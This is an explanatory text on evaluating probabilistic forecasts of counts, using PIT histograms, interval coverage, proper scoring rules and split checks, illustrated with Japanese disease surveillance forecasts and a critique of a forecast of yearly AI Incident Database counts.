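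Huang also compared the forecast probability of a week without cases, which averaged 45.6%, with the share of prefecture-weeks that had none, 45.1%. They agreed within each tenth of the forecasts too, sorted by their probability of zero. A negative binomial distribution with a low mean already gives zero a high probability, so this many zeros doesn't require a special mechanism. The Bayesian model included one, but it had little effect. The posterior probability that a prefecture-week was "at risk", meaning that its count came from the ordinary negative binomial part, had a median of 0.97.

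### Why intervals for counts cover too much

The one-week-ahead 50% intervals for single prefectures contained 78% of the syphilis counts. For a continuous outcome, this would mean that the forecasts were far too wide, but for low counts it is almost no evidence of that, as with item A in the supermarket.

A central 50% interval runs from the forecast's 25% point to its 75% point. For counts, these are the smallest counts l and u with P(l) ≥ 0.25 and P(u) ≥ 0.75. The interval includes both ends, so its probability is P(u) − P(l − 1). The first term is at least 0.75 and the second is below 0.25, so this probability is always above 50%, sometimes by a wide margin. For a Poisson forecast with mean 1, the 25% point is 0 and the 75% point is 2, because P(1) = 0.736 is just below 0.75. The "50%" interval from 0 to 2 therefore has a probability of 92%.

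| Poisson mean | 50% interval | Its probability | 95% interval | Its probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 90% | 0 to 1 | 99.5% |
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 92% | 0 to 3 | 98% |
| 10 | 8 to 12 | 57% | 4 to 17 | 98% |
| 100 | 93 to 107 | 55% | 81 to 120 | 95% |

Choosing the counts more cleverly doesn't always give a set with exactly the intended probability. In *Predictive inference for discrete-valued time series*, Faymonville, Jentsch and Paparoditis (2025) give an example in which tomorrow's air quality levels, 0 to 5, have probabilities 0.58, 0.20, 0.11, 0.09, 0.01 and 0.01. Levels 0 to 2 have a total probability of 0.89, which rises to 0.91 with levels 4 and 5 added, or to 0.98 with level 3 added instead. No set of levels has a probability of exactly 0.95. They suggest that the user instead pick a set of interest, such as "five cases or more", and the forecaster estimate its probability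 with a confidence interval.

The usual convention is to err on the side of too much coverage. *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals* (2020) calls one such method "conservative" because its bounds are guaranteed to cover at least the stated share of outcomes. Someone who checks intervals for counts therefore needs a different benchmark from the stated level. Huang uses the average probability that the model itself gives to its intervals:

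| Disease | 50% intervals: model's probability | Observed coverage | 95% intervals: model's probability | Observed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syphilis | 79.1% | 78.1% | 98.5% | 98.1% |
| EHEC | 80.2% | 82.9% | 98.3% | 98.4% |
| Legionellosis | 83.8% | 82.4% | 98.8% | 98.2% |
| Amebiasis | 88.2% | 87.7% | 99.1% | 99.0% |

By this measure, the syphilis forecasts are very slightly too narrow, although the coverage of their 50% intervals is 28 percentage points above the nominal level. Only the EHEC forecasts are clearly too wide.

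### National totals

A national health ministry also needs a forecast for the whole country. Huang's model treats the 47 counts as independent given the past, so its forecast for the national total is the distribution of their sum. The 95% intervals for the national total one week ahead contained the outcome in only 83% of weeks for syphilis, 86% for EHEC, 81% for legionellosis and 92% for amebiasis.

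The cause is shocks that hit all prefectures at once, and some of them are on the calendar. Clinics report fewer cases around New Year, around Obon in August and in Golden Week, a run of public holidays in spring. Such days fall in 63 of the 677 weeks:

| Disease | Coverage, holiday weeks | Coverage, other weeks | Average correlation between prefectures | Coverage after widening, all weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
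| Syphilis | 41% | 87% | 0.024 | 92% |
| EHEC | 71% | 87% | 0.018 | 96% |
| Legionellosis | 84% | 80% | 0.029 | 93% |
| Amebiasis | 75% | 94% | 0.009 | 95% |

Holidays don't explain the legionellosis figures at all, and the syphilis and EHEC intervals also missed too often in ordinary weeks. The explanation for these misses is a small correlation between the forecast errors of different prefectures, which has a large effect when the errors are summed. If 47 errors each have variance 1 and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their sum is 47 + 47 × 46 × ρ, which is 1 + 46ρ times the variance of a sum of independent errors. For ρ = 0.024 the factor is 2.1. The standard deviation is then 1.45 times what the model assumes, and a normal 95% interval would cover about 82% of outcomes. The formula is only approximate here because it assumes that all prefectures vary equally. For legionellosis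 it gives a factor of 2.3, while the observed variance outside holiday weeks was 3.2 times the model's.

None of this has to appear in a histogram of single counts, because each PIT value describes one count. Huang shows this with a simulation of ten sites in which shared shocks made the counts dependent, but each count kept a known negative binomial distribution. The 95% intervals for single counts covered 97% of outcomes whether the shocks were absent, moderate or strong. The intervals for the ten-site total covered 95%, 61% and 49% respectively. For real taxi journeys in Manhattan, the one-day 95% intervals covered 95% of the counts between pairs of districts, but the intervals for the daily total covered 61% of the days in 2019.

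Huang corrected the national intervals by widening them by a factor estimated from the errors of earlier weeks. They became 1.2 to 1.5 times as wide and covered 92% to 96% of the totals. Widening is the wrong correction for holidays, because the syphilis total fell below the interval in 56% of the holiday weeks. The forecasts for those weeks were too high, and the model should lower them, since the dates are known years in advance. Huang names holiday indicators as a natural extension.

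A pooled histogram also dilutes a fault confined to holiday weeks, which make up 9% of all weeks. If the PIT values in those weeks deviated from uniformity by 0.10, a serious fault, the pooled values would deviate by less than 0.01.

### When nearly every count is zero

Zeros cause a further difficulty. Suppose a rare disease has no cases in 95% of weeks and an outbreak in the other 5%. The number of cases in an outbreak is 1 plus a Poisson number with mean 9, so outbreaks average 10 cases and the true mean is 0.5 cases a week. A forecaster issues a Poisson distribution with mean 0.051 every week. Her mean is about a tenth of the true one, and she practically rules out an outbreak of 10 cases.

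Her PIT histogram is flat. Her forecast gives zero a probability of e^(−0.051) = 0.9503, almost exactly the true 0.95. The weeks without cases spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 0.9503, and all the outbreaks fall between 0.9503 and 1. With ten bins, the first nine bars have a long-run height of 0.09997 and the last has 0.1003. With twenty bins, the heights are 0.04999 and 0.0503. These differences are too small to detect with any realistic amount of data.

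Every bar below P(0) depends only on the share of zeros. If the forecast is the same every week and P(0) is above 0.9, a ten-bar histogram only compares the observed share of zeros with P(0). Narrower bins help in principle. With 100 bins, the last bar has a height of 0.05 instead of 0.01, and the four before it are nearly empty. But two years of data contain only 104 weeks and about five outbreaks, which is too little for a histogram with 100 bins.

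When the forecasts vary, the histogram contains more information about zeros. Suppose the only possible counts are 0 and 1, and a forecaster gives zero a probability of 0.4 in half of the weeks and 0.8 in the other half, while the true probability is always 0.6. Her average forecast is correct, but the histogram is uneven. The first four of ten bars have a height of 0.113, the next four 0.071 and the last two 0.133. Resin and colleagues note that for an outcome with two possible values, uniform randomised PIT values are equivalent to auto-calibration, the strictest calibration condition. The equivalence fails when there are more possible values.

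A better way to check forecasts of rare outbreaks is to look at the nonzero counts separately. The previous section's warning about outbreak months applies here, because a histogram of ordinary PIT values for nonzero weeks would look bad even for a perfect forecaster. The forecast has to be conditioned on the same event. *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration* (2026) calls this *outcome-conditional calibration*, and points out that calibration over all outcomes generally doesn't imply it. For nonzero counts it works like this:

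1. Check the probability of zero against the observed share of zeros, as Huang did, in groups of similar forecasts.
2. For each week with at least one case, replace P(y) with [P(y) − P(0)] / [1 − P(0)], which is the forecast CDF given that the count isn't zero.
3. Draw the PIT histogram of these weeks with the new CDF.

In the example, the forecast CDF given at least one case is 0.975 at a count of 1, so any outbreak with two or more cases falls in the last bar of the histogram. That bar contains practically all the outbreaks instead of a tenth of them, and even five outbreaks would be enough to reveal the misfit. In the amebiasis data, 22% of the prefecture-weeks have at least one case, which leaves about 7,000 nonzero counts for such a histogram.

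### Flat histograms from poor forecasts

A flat histogram is necessary but not sufficient for good forecasts. The climatological forecaster gets one by always issuing the long-run distribution. Gneiting and colleagues give another example, in which every forecast is biased.

They call him the unfocused forecaster. He knows the true distribution, a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1, but he mixes it half and half with a copy shifted by 1. The shift is upwards or downwards at random. His PIT values are still exactly uniform. To see why, take μ = 0 and let Φ be the standard normal CDF:

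1. With an upward shift, his forecast CDF at x is ½[Φ(x) + Φ(x − 1)]. With a downward shift it is ½[Φ(x) + Φ(x + 1)].
2. Choose any probability p, and let x be the point where the upward forecast reaches p. The downward forecast reaches p at x − 1, because ½[Φ(x − 1) + Φ(x)] is the same sum.
3. The true chances of an outcome at or below these two points are Φ(x) and Φ(x − 1).
4. Both shifts are equally common, so a PIT value is at most p with probability ½[Φ(x) + Φ(x − 1)], which is p.

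After an upward shift, the outcome falls below the forecaster's median 69% of the time, and after a downward shift 31% of the time. These biases alone would push too many PIT values towards 0 and 1. The forecasts are also wider than the true distribution, which alone would push too many values towards the middle, and the two effects cancel exactly.

Thomas Hamill's 2001 example shows that forecast errors can cancel only approximately and still leave a PIT histogram that looks uniform. A master forecaster hands each task at random to one of three students. One student's mean is half a unit too high, another's is half a unit too low, and the third has the right mean but a variance of 1.69 instead of 1. The distribution of the PIT values differs from uniformity by at most 0.0032. The 5% critical value of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is that small only with about 180,000 independent values.

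Suppose weekly cases are Poisson with mean 2 in quiet weeks and mean 8 in busy weeks, and the two kinds of week alternate. A count version of the climatological forecaster issues the even mixture of the two distributions every week. In the long run the counts follow this mixture, so the randomised PIT values are uniform and the non-randomised histogram is flat. A rootogram also shows no misfit, because every count occurs as often as forecast. But the forecast is of little use, because it gives 8 or more cases a 27% chance every week, when the true chance is 0.1% in quiet weeks and 55% in busy ones.

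### Scores that tell the forecasters apart

The mixture forecaster is calibrated but not sharp, and a proper scoring rule measures both. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by issuing the distribution that she believes in, and strictly proper if no other distribution does as well. Two strictly proper rules for counts are

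log score = −log p(y)

ranked probability score = Σ [P(k) − 1(y ≤ k)]², summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

Here p(y) is the forecast probability of the observed count y, and 1(y ≤ k) is 1 if y is at most k and 0 otherwise. Lower values of both scores are better.

Let g be the true distribution and G its CDF. The expected log score of a forecast p, with CDF P, exceeds that of the truth by Σ g(y) log[g(y)/p(y)], which is positive unless p = g. For the ranked probability score, each term has expected value [P(k) − G(k)]² + G(k)[1 − G(k)]. The second part doesn't depend on the forecast, and the first is zero only if P(k) = G(k).

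R-universe's *Prediction scores* explains that non-strict proper rules ignore some aspect of the forecast, typically because they depend only on summaries such as its mean or variance. The squared error, for example, gives the same score to a Poisson and a negative binomial forecast with the same mean, even though they assign different probabilities to large counts.

For the quiet and busy weeks, the scores of the mixture forecaster and of an ideal forecaster who knows which kind of week is coming are:

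| | Log score, ideal | Log score, mixture | Ranked probability score, ideal | Ranked probability score, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet week with 2 cases | 1.31 | 1.96 | 0.31 | 1.44 |
| Busy week with 8 cases | 1.97 | 2.66 | 0.65 | 2.02 |
| Long-run average | 2.08 | 2.58 | 1.18 | 2.10 |

If 2 cases are observed, the mixture's log score is −log 0.141 = 1.96, because it gives that count a probability of 0.141. For the ranked probability score, the mixture's CDF at 0, 1, 2 and 3 is 0.068, 0.205, 0.345 and 0.450. The first two terms are 0.068² and 0.205², and from a count of 2 onwards the terms are (1 − 0.345)², (1 − 0.450)² and so on. The long-run difference of 0.50 in the log score means that the ideal forecaster gives the outcomes about 65% more probability on geometric average.

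A score is informative only when compared with another score, so we can't tell from 2.58 alone that a better forecast exists. Calibration tests based on scores wouldn't help either, because the mixture forecaster's average score and the average score expected under her forecasts are both 2.58.

The rare-outbreak example shows how differently the two scores can react. The forecaster with a mean of 0.051 and the true distribution compare as follows:

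| | True distribution | Poisson, mean 0.051 |
|---|---|---|
| Log score | 0.32 | 2.32 |
| Ranked probability score | 0.479 | 0.497 |
| Absolute error of the median | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The log score depends only on the probability of the count that occurred. An outbreak of 10 cases gives the Poisson forecast a log score of 44.9, compared with 5.0 for the true distribution, and these rare penalties dominate the average. The ranked probability score depends on the squared differences between the two CDFs, which are very small because the differences never exceed 0.05. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* describes the log score as susceptible to outliers and the ranked probability score as stable. Stability is useful when an outlier is a reporting error, but here the outliers are the outbreaks, so a stable score hides the Poisson forecast's fault. Computing both scores is safer. The surveillance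 package does this, and also computes the two simpler scores listed in RDocumentation's *Proper Scoring Rules for Poisson or Negative Binomial Predictions*.

The absolute error can't distinguish between the two forecasts, because both have a median of zero. Kolassa considers the mean absolute error and measures derived from it inherently unsuitable for count data, and used the randomised PIT and proper scoring rules to compare forecasts of daily retail sales.

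Huang used the weighted interval score, which approximates the ranked probability score from nine points of the forecast distribution. For syphilis, averaged over horizons of one to four weeks, the results were:

| Forecast | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals | Weighted interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang's model | 78% | 98% | 0.503 |
| Transformer network | 78% | 98% | 0.507 |
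| Bayesian model | 78% | 98% | 0.525 |
| No change from last count | 62% | 95% | 0.690 |

The no-change forecast has coverage closest to the stated levels, and its 95% intervals cover exactly 95% of the observations, but it has by far the worst score. Good 95% intervals should cover about 98% of counts this low, so the no-change intervals are probably too narrow. The other three forecasts have identical coverage and differ only in score. The gap in score between Huang's model and the Bayesian model is clearly larger than chance would produce (95% interval 0.013 to 0.031), but the gap between Huang's model and the transformer is not. The comparison is a little unfair to the Bayesian model because Huang developed the neural model on the syphilis data and some of the Bayesian model's parameters hadn't converged.

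### Splitting the histogram

A split histogram can expose the mixture forecaster without a rival. Here are the long-run heights of five bars for the quiet and busy weeks:

| PIT range | All weeks | Quiet weeks | Busy weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.2 | 0.20 | 0.397 | 0.003 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 0.20 | 0.374 | 0.026 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 0.20 | 0.214 | 0.186 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 0.20 | 0.014 | 0.386 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 0.20 | 0.000 | 0.400 |

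This works only if the analyst knows something that separates the two kinds of week, such as the season or last week's count. Splitting by the forecast doesn't help with the mixture forecaster, because her forecast never changes. She also satisfies auto-calibration, since the outcomes are distributed exactly as her forecast states. Splitting by the forecast does work for the unfocused forecaster, because his forecasts visibly lean to one side or the other, and grouping them by the direction of the lean reveals the bias.

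Splitting the occasions by one feature of the forecast can also miss errors. Resin and colleagues construct an example with three possible outcomes and six equally common forecasts. Two of the forecasts give the lowest outcome a probability of 0.4, but its true probability is 0.6 after one and 0.2 after the other. Grouping the occasions by the forecast probability of the lowest outcome hides this, because the outcome occurs 40% of the time across the two. All six forecasts are wrong, yet the example passes every check in their hierarchy except the strictest one and a newer one, *double PIT calibration*, which compares the distribution of the plain values P(y) with the one that the forecasts imply. The newer check can also miss errors, because another of their examples passes it and fails all the others.

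An analyst has to choose splits that match plausible faults in the forecasts. For the Japanese data, the natural splits are by holiday, because clinics report less then; by prefecture size, because counts in Tokyo and the rural prefectures differ so much; and by year, because syphilis increased so fast. With finer splits, chance variation becomes a problem again. One ten-bar histogram for each prefecture gives 470 bars, and even perfect forecasts would put about 23 of them outside their 95% limits. Three groups of prefectures, ordered by size, would have about 10,600 PIT values each, and chance would move a typical bar by only about 3% of its height, or somewhat more because of the shared shocks.

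Splitting scores by period is also useful. For EHEC, Huang's model scored 1.0% better than the transformer over the whole period. However, the transformer was better by 0.011 from 2012 to 2015, and Huang's model was better by 0.026 during the pandemic years 2020 and 2021. The bootstrap intervals for both differences exclude zero. Huang made 44 such comparisons without adjusting for their number and treats them as exploratory.

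## Yearly AI incident counts: a forecast checked on three years

Huang had almost 32,000 forecasts to check for each disease. A forecast of yearly totals gets one outcome a year, so an analyst may have only a handful to check it against. One such forecast predicts how many incidents will be recorded each year in the AI Incident Database, an open collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. A team began the forecast at a 2025 hackathon organised by the AI safety organisations Apart Research and BlueDot Impact. In its announcement, *AI Incident Forecasting*, the team predicted 6 to 11 times as many incidents within five years. It wrote up the method in January 2026.

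### How the team made the forecast

The method isn't Bayesian. It uses a Poisson regression for the yearly totals, in which the logarithm of the expected total depends on the year t. Its core is a trend with a hinge at 2021:

log μ_t = a + bt + c × max(0, t − 2021)

Here b is the growth rate up to 2021 and c is the extra growth afterwards. The team also allowed some curvature, gave recent years more weight, and adjusted the expected totals to prevent dips.

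A Poisson distribution around μ_t would be too narrow if the trend is uncertain, so the team simulated the uncertainty:

1. Resample the gaps between the recorded and the fitted totals and refit the trend. The refitted trends do the job that posterior draws did in the sales forecasts.
2. Add random variation in growth from a negative binomial distribution. A "growth-uncertainty factor" sets its size.
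3. Repeat many times. The middle 90% of the simulated totals form the 90% prediction interval.

The median forecast rises from 302 incidents in 2025 to 1,902 in 2030, with a 90% interval of roughly 1,250 to 2,500 for 2030.

### The test on 2022 to 2024

To test the method, the team fitted the model to the years before 2022 and forecast 2022, then did the same for 2023 and 2024:

| Year | Forecast | Recorded | Excess over the forecast |
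|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 91 | 98 | 8% |
| 2023 | 120 | 149 | 24% |
| 2024 | 204 | 215 | 5% |

The model's average error was 15.7 incidents, compared with 26.4 for a simple baseline that scaled up the average of the last three years by recent growth. The baseline was closer in 2022 and 2023, so the model's advantage comes entirely from 2024, when the baseline forecast 160 incidents. The team acknowledges this and argues that a forecast matters most when growth accelerates.

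All three recorded totals fell inside the 90% intervals, and the team called the uncertainty "slightly conservative but well-calibrated" for these years.

### What three hits can establish

If the intervals have a true coverage of c and the years are independent, the chance that all three counts fall inside their intervals is c³. This is 73% for intervals with 90% coverage and 12.5% for intervals with 50% coverage, so three hits don't clearly separate a good forecaster from one whose intervals miss half the time.

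The usual way to express this is a lower bound on the coverage. The one-sided 95% bound is the value of c at which the observed run of hits would have a chance of only 5%. For three hits, c³ = 0.05 gives c = 0.37, so the data are compatible with any coverage above 37%. For n hits in n years, the bound is 0.05^(1/n):

| Hits in a row | Lower bound on coverage | Chance of this run at 90% coverage |
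|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 73% |
| 14 | 81% | 23% |
| 29 | 90% | 5% |

Without a miss, the bound takes 14 years to rise above 80%. A forecaster with correct 90% intervals would get 14 hits in a row less than a quarter of the time, and after a miss she would need more years.

A Bayesian calculation gives a slightly higher lower bound. With a uniform prior on the coverage, the posterior probability after three hits that the coverage is below c is c⁴. The posterior mean is 80%, and there is a 5% chance that the coverage is below 47%. Most of the difference from 37% comes from the prior, which puts half its weight on coverage above 50%.

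### Tuning and testing on the same years

These calculations assume that the team fixed the intervals before seeing the outcomes, but it chose their width using the same three years. With a growth-uncertainty factor near 0.60, the 2023 count fell outside its interval. The team settled on 0.686, close to the smallest value that covers all three years. With three outcomes, coverage can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and 1 is the closest to 90%. Tuning the width for 90% coverage therefore produces three hits in three, whether the model is good or bad.

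To estimate how often such intervals would cover a new year, we measure each year's error in units of the model's spread and assume that the errors of the three tuning years and the new year are equally likely to come in any order of size. The tuned interval is just wide enough for the largest of the three tuning errors, so the new year falls outside it only if its error is the largest of the four, which has a probability of 1/4. The expected coverage is therefore about 75%, or slightly more because the chosen factor is a little above the minimum. With nine tuning years, the same rule would give 90%.

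A fairer check is to tune the interval's width on two of the years and test it on the third. An interval just wide enough for the 8% and 5% excesses of 2022 and 2024 would miss the 24% excess of 2023, but one tuned on 2023 and either other year would cover the third, so two of the three tests would succeed.

The hinge raises a similar problem. The team put it at 2021 because the recorded counts began to climb around then, which a forecaster at the start of 2022 could not have known. In the equation above, the hinge term is zero for every year up to 2021, so the team could not estimate c from the data available for the 2022 forecast. For the 2023 forecast, they had to estimate it from the 2022 count alone. Refitting the parameters at each step keeps later counts out of the estimates, but the choice of 2021 as the hinge year still relied on them.

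### PIT values for three years

The team checked only coverage, but the forecasts also give approximate PIT values. For plain Poisson forecasts with means of 91, 120 and 204, the intervals from P(y − 1) to P(y) are in the second column:

| Year | PIT interval, Poisson | PIT value, wider forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.755 to 0.786 | 0.68 |
| 2023 | 0.994 to 0.995 | 0.91 |
| 2024 | 0.771 to 0.791 | 0.63 |

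All three PIT values lie above 0.75. In a ten-bar histogram, two would fall in the eighth bar, one in the last and none in the other eight, so the histogram is useless here, but the individual values are informative. Under a Poisson forecast with mean 120, the chance of a total of 149 or more is about 1 in 170, so plain Poisson forecasts were too narrow, too low or both.

The evidence that the forecasts were too low is weaker. If the forecasts are right, each PIT value is equally likely to fall above or below 0.5, so three values land on the same side with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4. The chance that all three exceed 0.75 is 1 in 64, but that threshold was chosen after looking at the values. A real bias is still plausible, because a model that learns growth from past years will lag while growth speeds up. The recorded total rose by 52% in 2023, while the forecast was for a 22% rise.

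The last column of the table allows for the team's wider intervals. The team gives the intervals' average "relative width" as 1.682 without defining the term. It seems to mean the ratio of the upper limit to the lower, which gives a 2023 interval from about 93 to 156, with the recorded 149 near the top. If it meant the width divided by the forecast, the 2023 interval would be about 200 incidents wide, and a slightly narrower one would probably still have included 149. The column is calculated by assuming the same ratio of limits for every year and a normal distribution for the logarithm of the total.

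By this rough calculation, the 2023 total is no longer surprising. However, widening a forecast around the same median moves its PIT value towards 1/2 but never past it, so all three values are still above 1/2 and the chance of 1 in 4 is unchanged.

### The total for 2025

The forecast for 2025 had a median of 302. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 362 recorded incidents for that year, 20% more. TechRound reports a count of 346 by the news site Cybernews. Under a plain Poisson forecast, the chance of 362 or more would be about 1 in 2,300. An interval around 302 whose upper limit is 1.682 times its lower limit would run from 233 to 392 and contain both counts. The total would still be above the median again, and four in a row on the same side happen by chance one time in eight.

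The 2025 forecast is also a different kind of test from the other three. The team scaled up the incidents already recorded in 2025, using the share of the yearly total that earlier years had reached by the same month. It didn't use this step for 2022 to 2024, so the results for those years don't test it.

The headline 6-fold to 11-fold rise depends on its starting point. The team divides the 2030 interval by 215, which it describes as the figure for 2025, but its own table lists 215 as the 2024 total and 302 as the median for 2025. The rise is 4-fold to 8-fold relative to 302, and roughly 3.5-fold to 7-fold relative to 362. Reaching the 2030 interval from 302 would require average growth of 33% to 53% a year. At 20% a year, the 2030 total would be about 750, far below the interval. At 55% a year, the growth in the Stanford figures in 2025, it would be about 2,700, just above the interval.

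The team lists several limits of its own:

- The model assumes that incidents keep rising indefinitely, although growth would probably level off once AI is fully adopted.
- It takes no account of future policy, such as the EU AI Act.
- The database contains only public incidents, and its rules and definitions change.
- One person compiled half of the reports, which may favour some kinds of incident.
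- The newest year is incomplete because incidents enter the database late.

### Late reports and revised counts

The last limit affects the test as well as the forecast, because the counts used to check the forecast keep changing. Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026) warns that the database is updated for past years too. The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* says users should not treat the database as a "static data product".

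The published figures for 2024 show how much this matters. Here is the PIT interval of the Poisson forecast with mean 204 for each of them:

| Source | Incidents in 2024 | PIT interval, Poisson |
|---|---|---|
| The hackathon team | 215 | 0.77 to 0.79 |
| Stanford HAI | 233 | 0.975 to 0.979 |
| The National's *When AI goes wrong* (2025) | 265 | above 0.9999 |

Late reports can't explain all of these differences, because the highest figure dates from July 2025, before the team did its work. The team merged the list of incidents with a separate file of risk classifications, and incidents missing from that file may have dropped out. Other counts may date incidents differently. If the team's method consistently finds about 8% fewer incidents than Stanford HAI's, the comparable total for 2025 would be about 334 instead of 362.

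The database was still adding 2025 incidents in mid-2026. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists 148 incidents added from May to July 2026. At least 37 of them happened in 2025, four in 2024 and three in 2023. If the Stanford total uses the same dates, the 2025 count had reached at least 399 by August. The same forecast interval, 233 to 392, would then have contained the total in April but not in August.

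Some additions reflect the editors' choices. Atherton, who edits the database, followed up reports of manipulated videos around an election in Kosovo and worked backwards through local coverage. Six of the 37 incidents from 2025 came from that search. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

Late reports also bias the forecasts. If the latest year's count is 10% short when the forecaster fits the model, she starts from too low a level and estimates too little growth. Razakason, Racek and colleagues (2026) note that reporting delays in armed conflict databases can also bias short-term analyses and forecasts.

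The standard remedy is *nowcasting*, which estimates how many events have happened but aren't yet in the data. Suppose that a share p of a year's incidents is in the database by the following April, and that n are there now. If the yearly total is Poisson with mean μ, the number still missing is Poisson with mean μ(1 − p), whatever n is. With a flat prior on μ, the forecast for the missing incidents is a negative binomial distribution with mean (n + 1)(1 − p)/p. For n = 362 and p = 0.9, that is about 40 incidents with a standard deviation of 7, for a final total of about 402. If p is 0.8 instead, the total is about 453. Uncertainty about p therefore affects the total much more than the Poisson variation does.

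The team proposes estimating this share from the weekly snapshots of the database, which go back to March 2021. The snapshots would also allow a stricter test, in which the forecaster fits the model for each year from 2022 to 2024 using only the snapshot from the start of that year. She would also need to decide in advance which recorded total to use as the outcome, such as the total 12 months after the year ends.

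### Three forecasts of deepfake incidents

A correction for late reports still leaves the choice of model. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, analysed 296 deepfake incidents in the same database, from March 2017 to September 2025. They found that 97.7% of incidents since 2021 came to light within four months, so they scaled up the counts of the last four months, by as much as five times for the most recent one. They then forecast the next 12 months with three models:

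| Model | Incidents a month | 95% interval | What the model assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 2.6 | 0 to 6 | The peak has passed |
| ARIMA | 8.8 | 5 to 12 | Counts settle at a raised level |
| Prophet | 16.4 | 12 to 21 | Recent growth continues |

The lowest and highest intervals don't overlap, so at least one of the three must be wrong. The average from February to September 2025 was 13.2 a month, and only the Prophet interval contains that value. Abraham and colleagues interpret the disagreement as a sign of large uncertainty and recommend planning for several scenarios.

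The intervals are also too narrow for the count in a single month. A Poisson distribution with mean 8.8 has a 95% interval of 4 to 15, wider than the table's 5 to 12, and Abraham and colleagues found that the deepfake counts vary more than Poisson counts would. The intervals make more sense as ranges for the average monthly level.

They also report the average of the three forecasts, 9.3 a month, but without an interval. A forecaster who finds the models equally plausible could mix their distributions with equal weights. If each distribution is roughly normal, the mixture has a standard deviation of about 6 incidents, compared with 1.5 to 2.3 for the separate models. Nearly all of the extra spread comes from the differences between the three forecasts.

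The four-month window may be too short. Atherton's list contains at least six incidents involving faked images or videos of real people that happened between May and September 2025 but were added to the database between May and July 2026. The correction seems to allow for the time until someone first reports an incident, but not for the time until an editor adds it. Sean McGregor, who directs the organisation behind the database and co-wrote the deepfake study, ended a May 2026 presentation of this work by saying "Nowcasting is possible! But also super hard" (McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*).

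Even a well-calibrated forecast of recorded incidents may be a poor guide to harm. Abraham and colleagues compared the database's counts of self-driving car incidents with the collision reports that companies must file in California. The monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.12. The database recorded up to four incidents a month and the state up to 22. Stanford HAI reports a similar gap for AI incidents in general. An OECD monitor, which collects incidents automatically from news in many languages, counted 435 in January 2026 alone, more than the AI Incident Database recorded for all of 2025.
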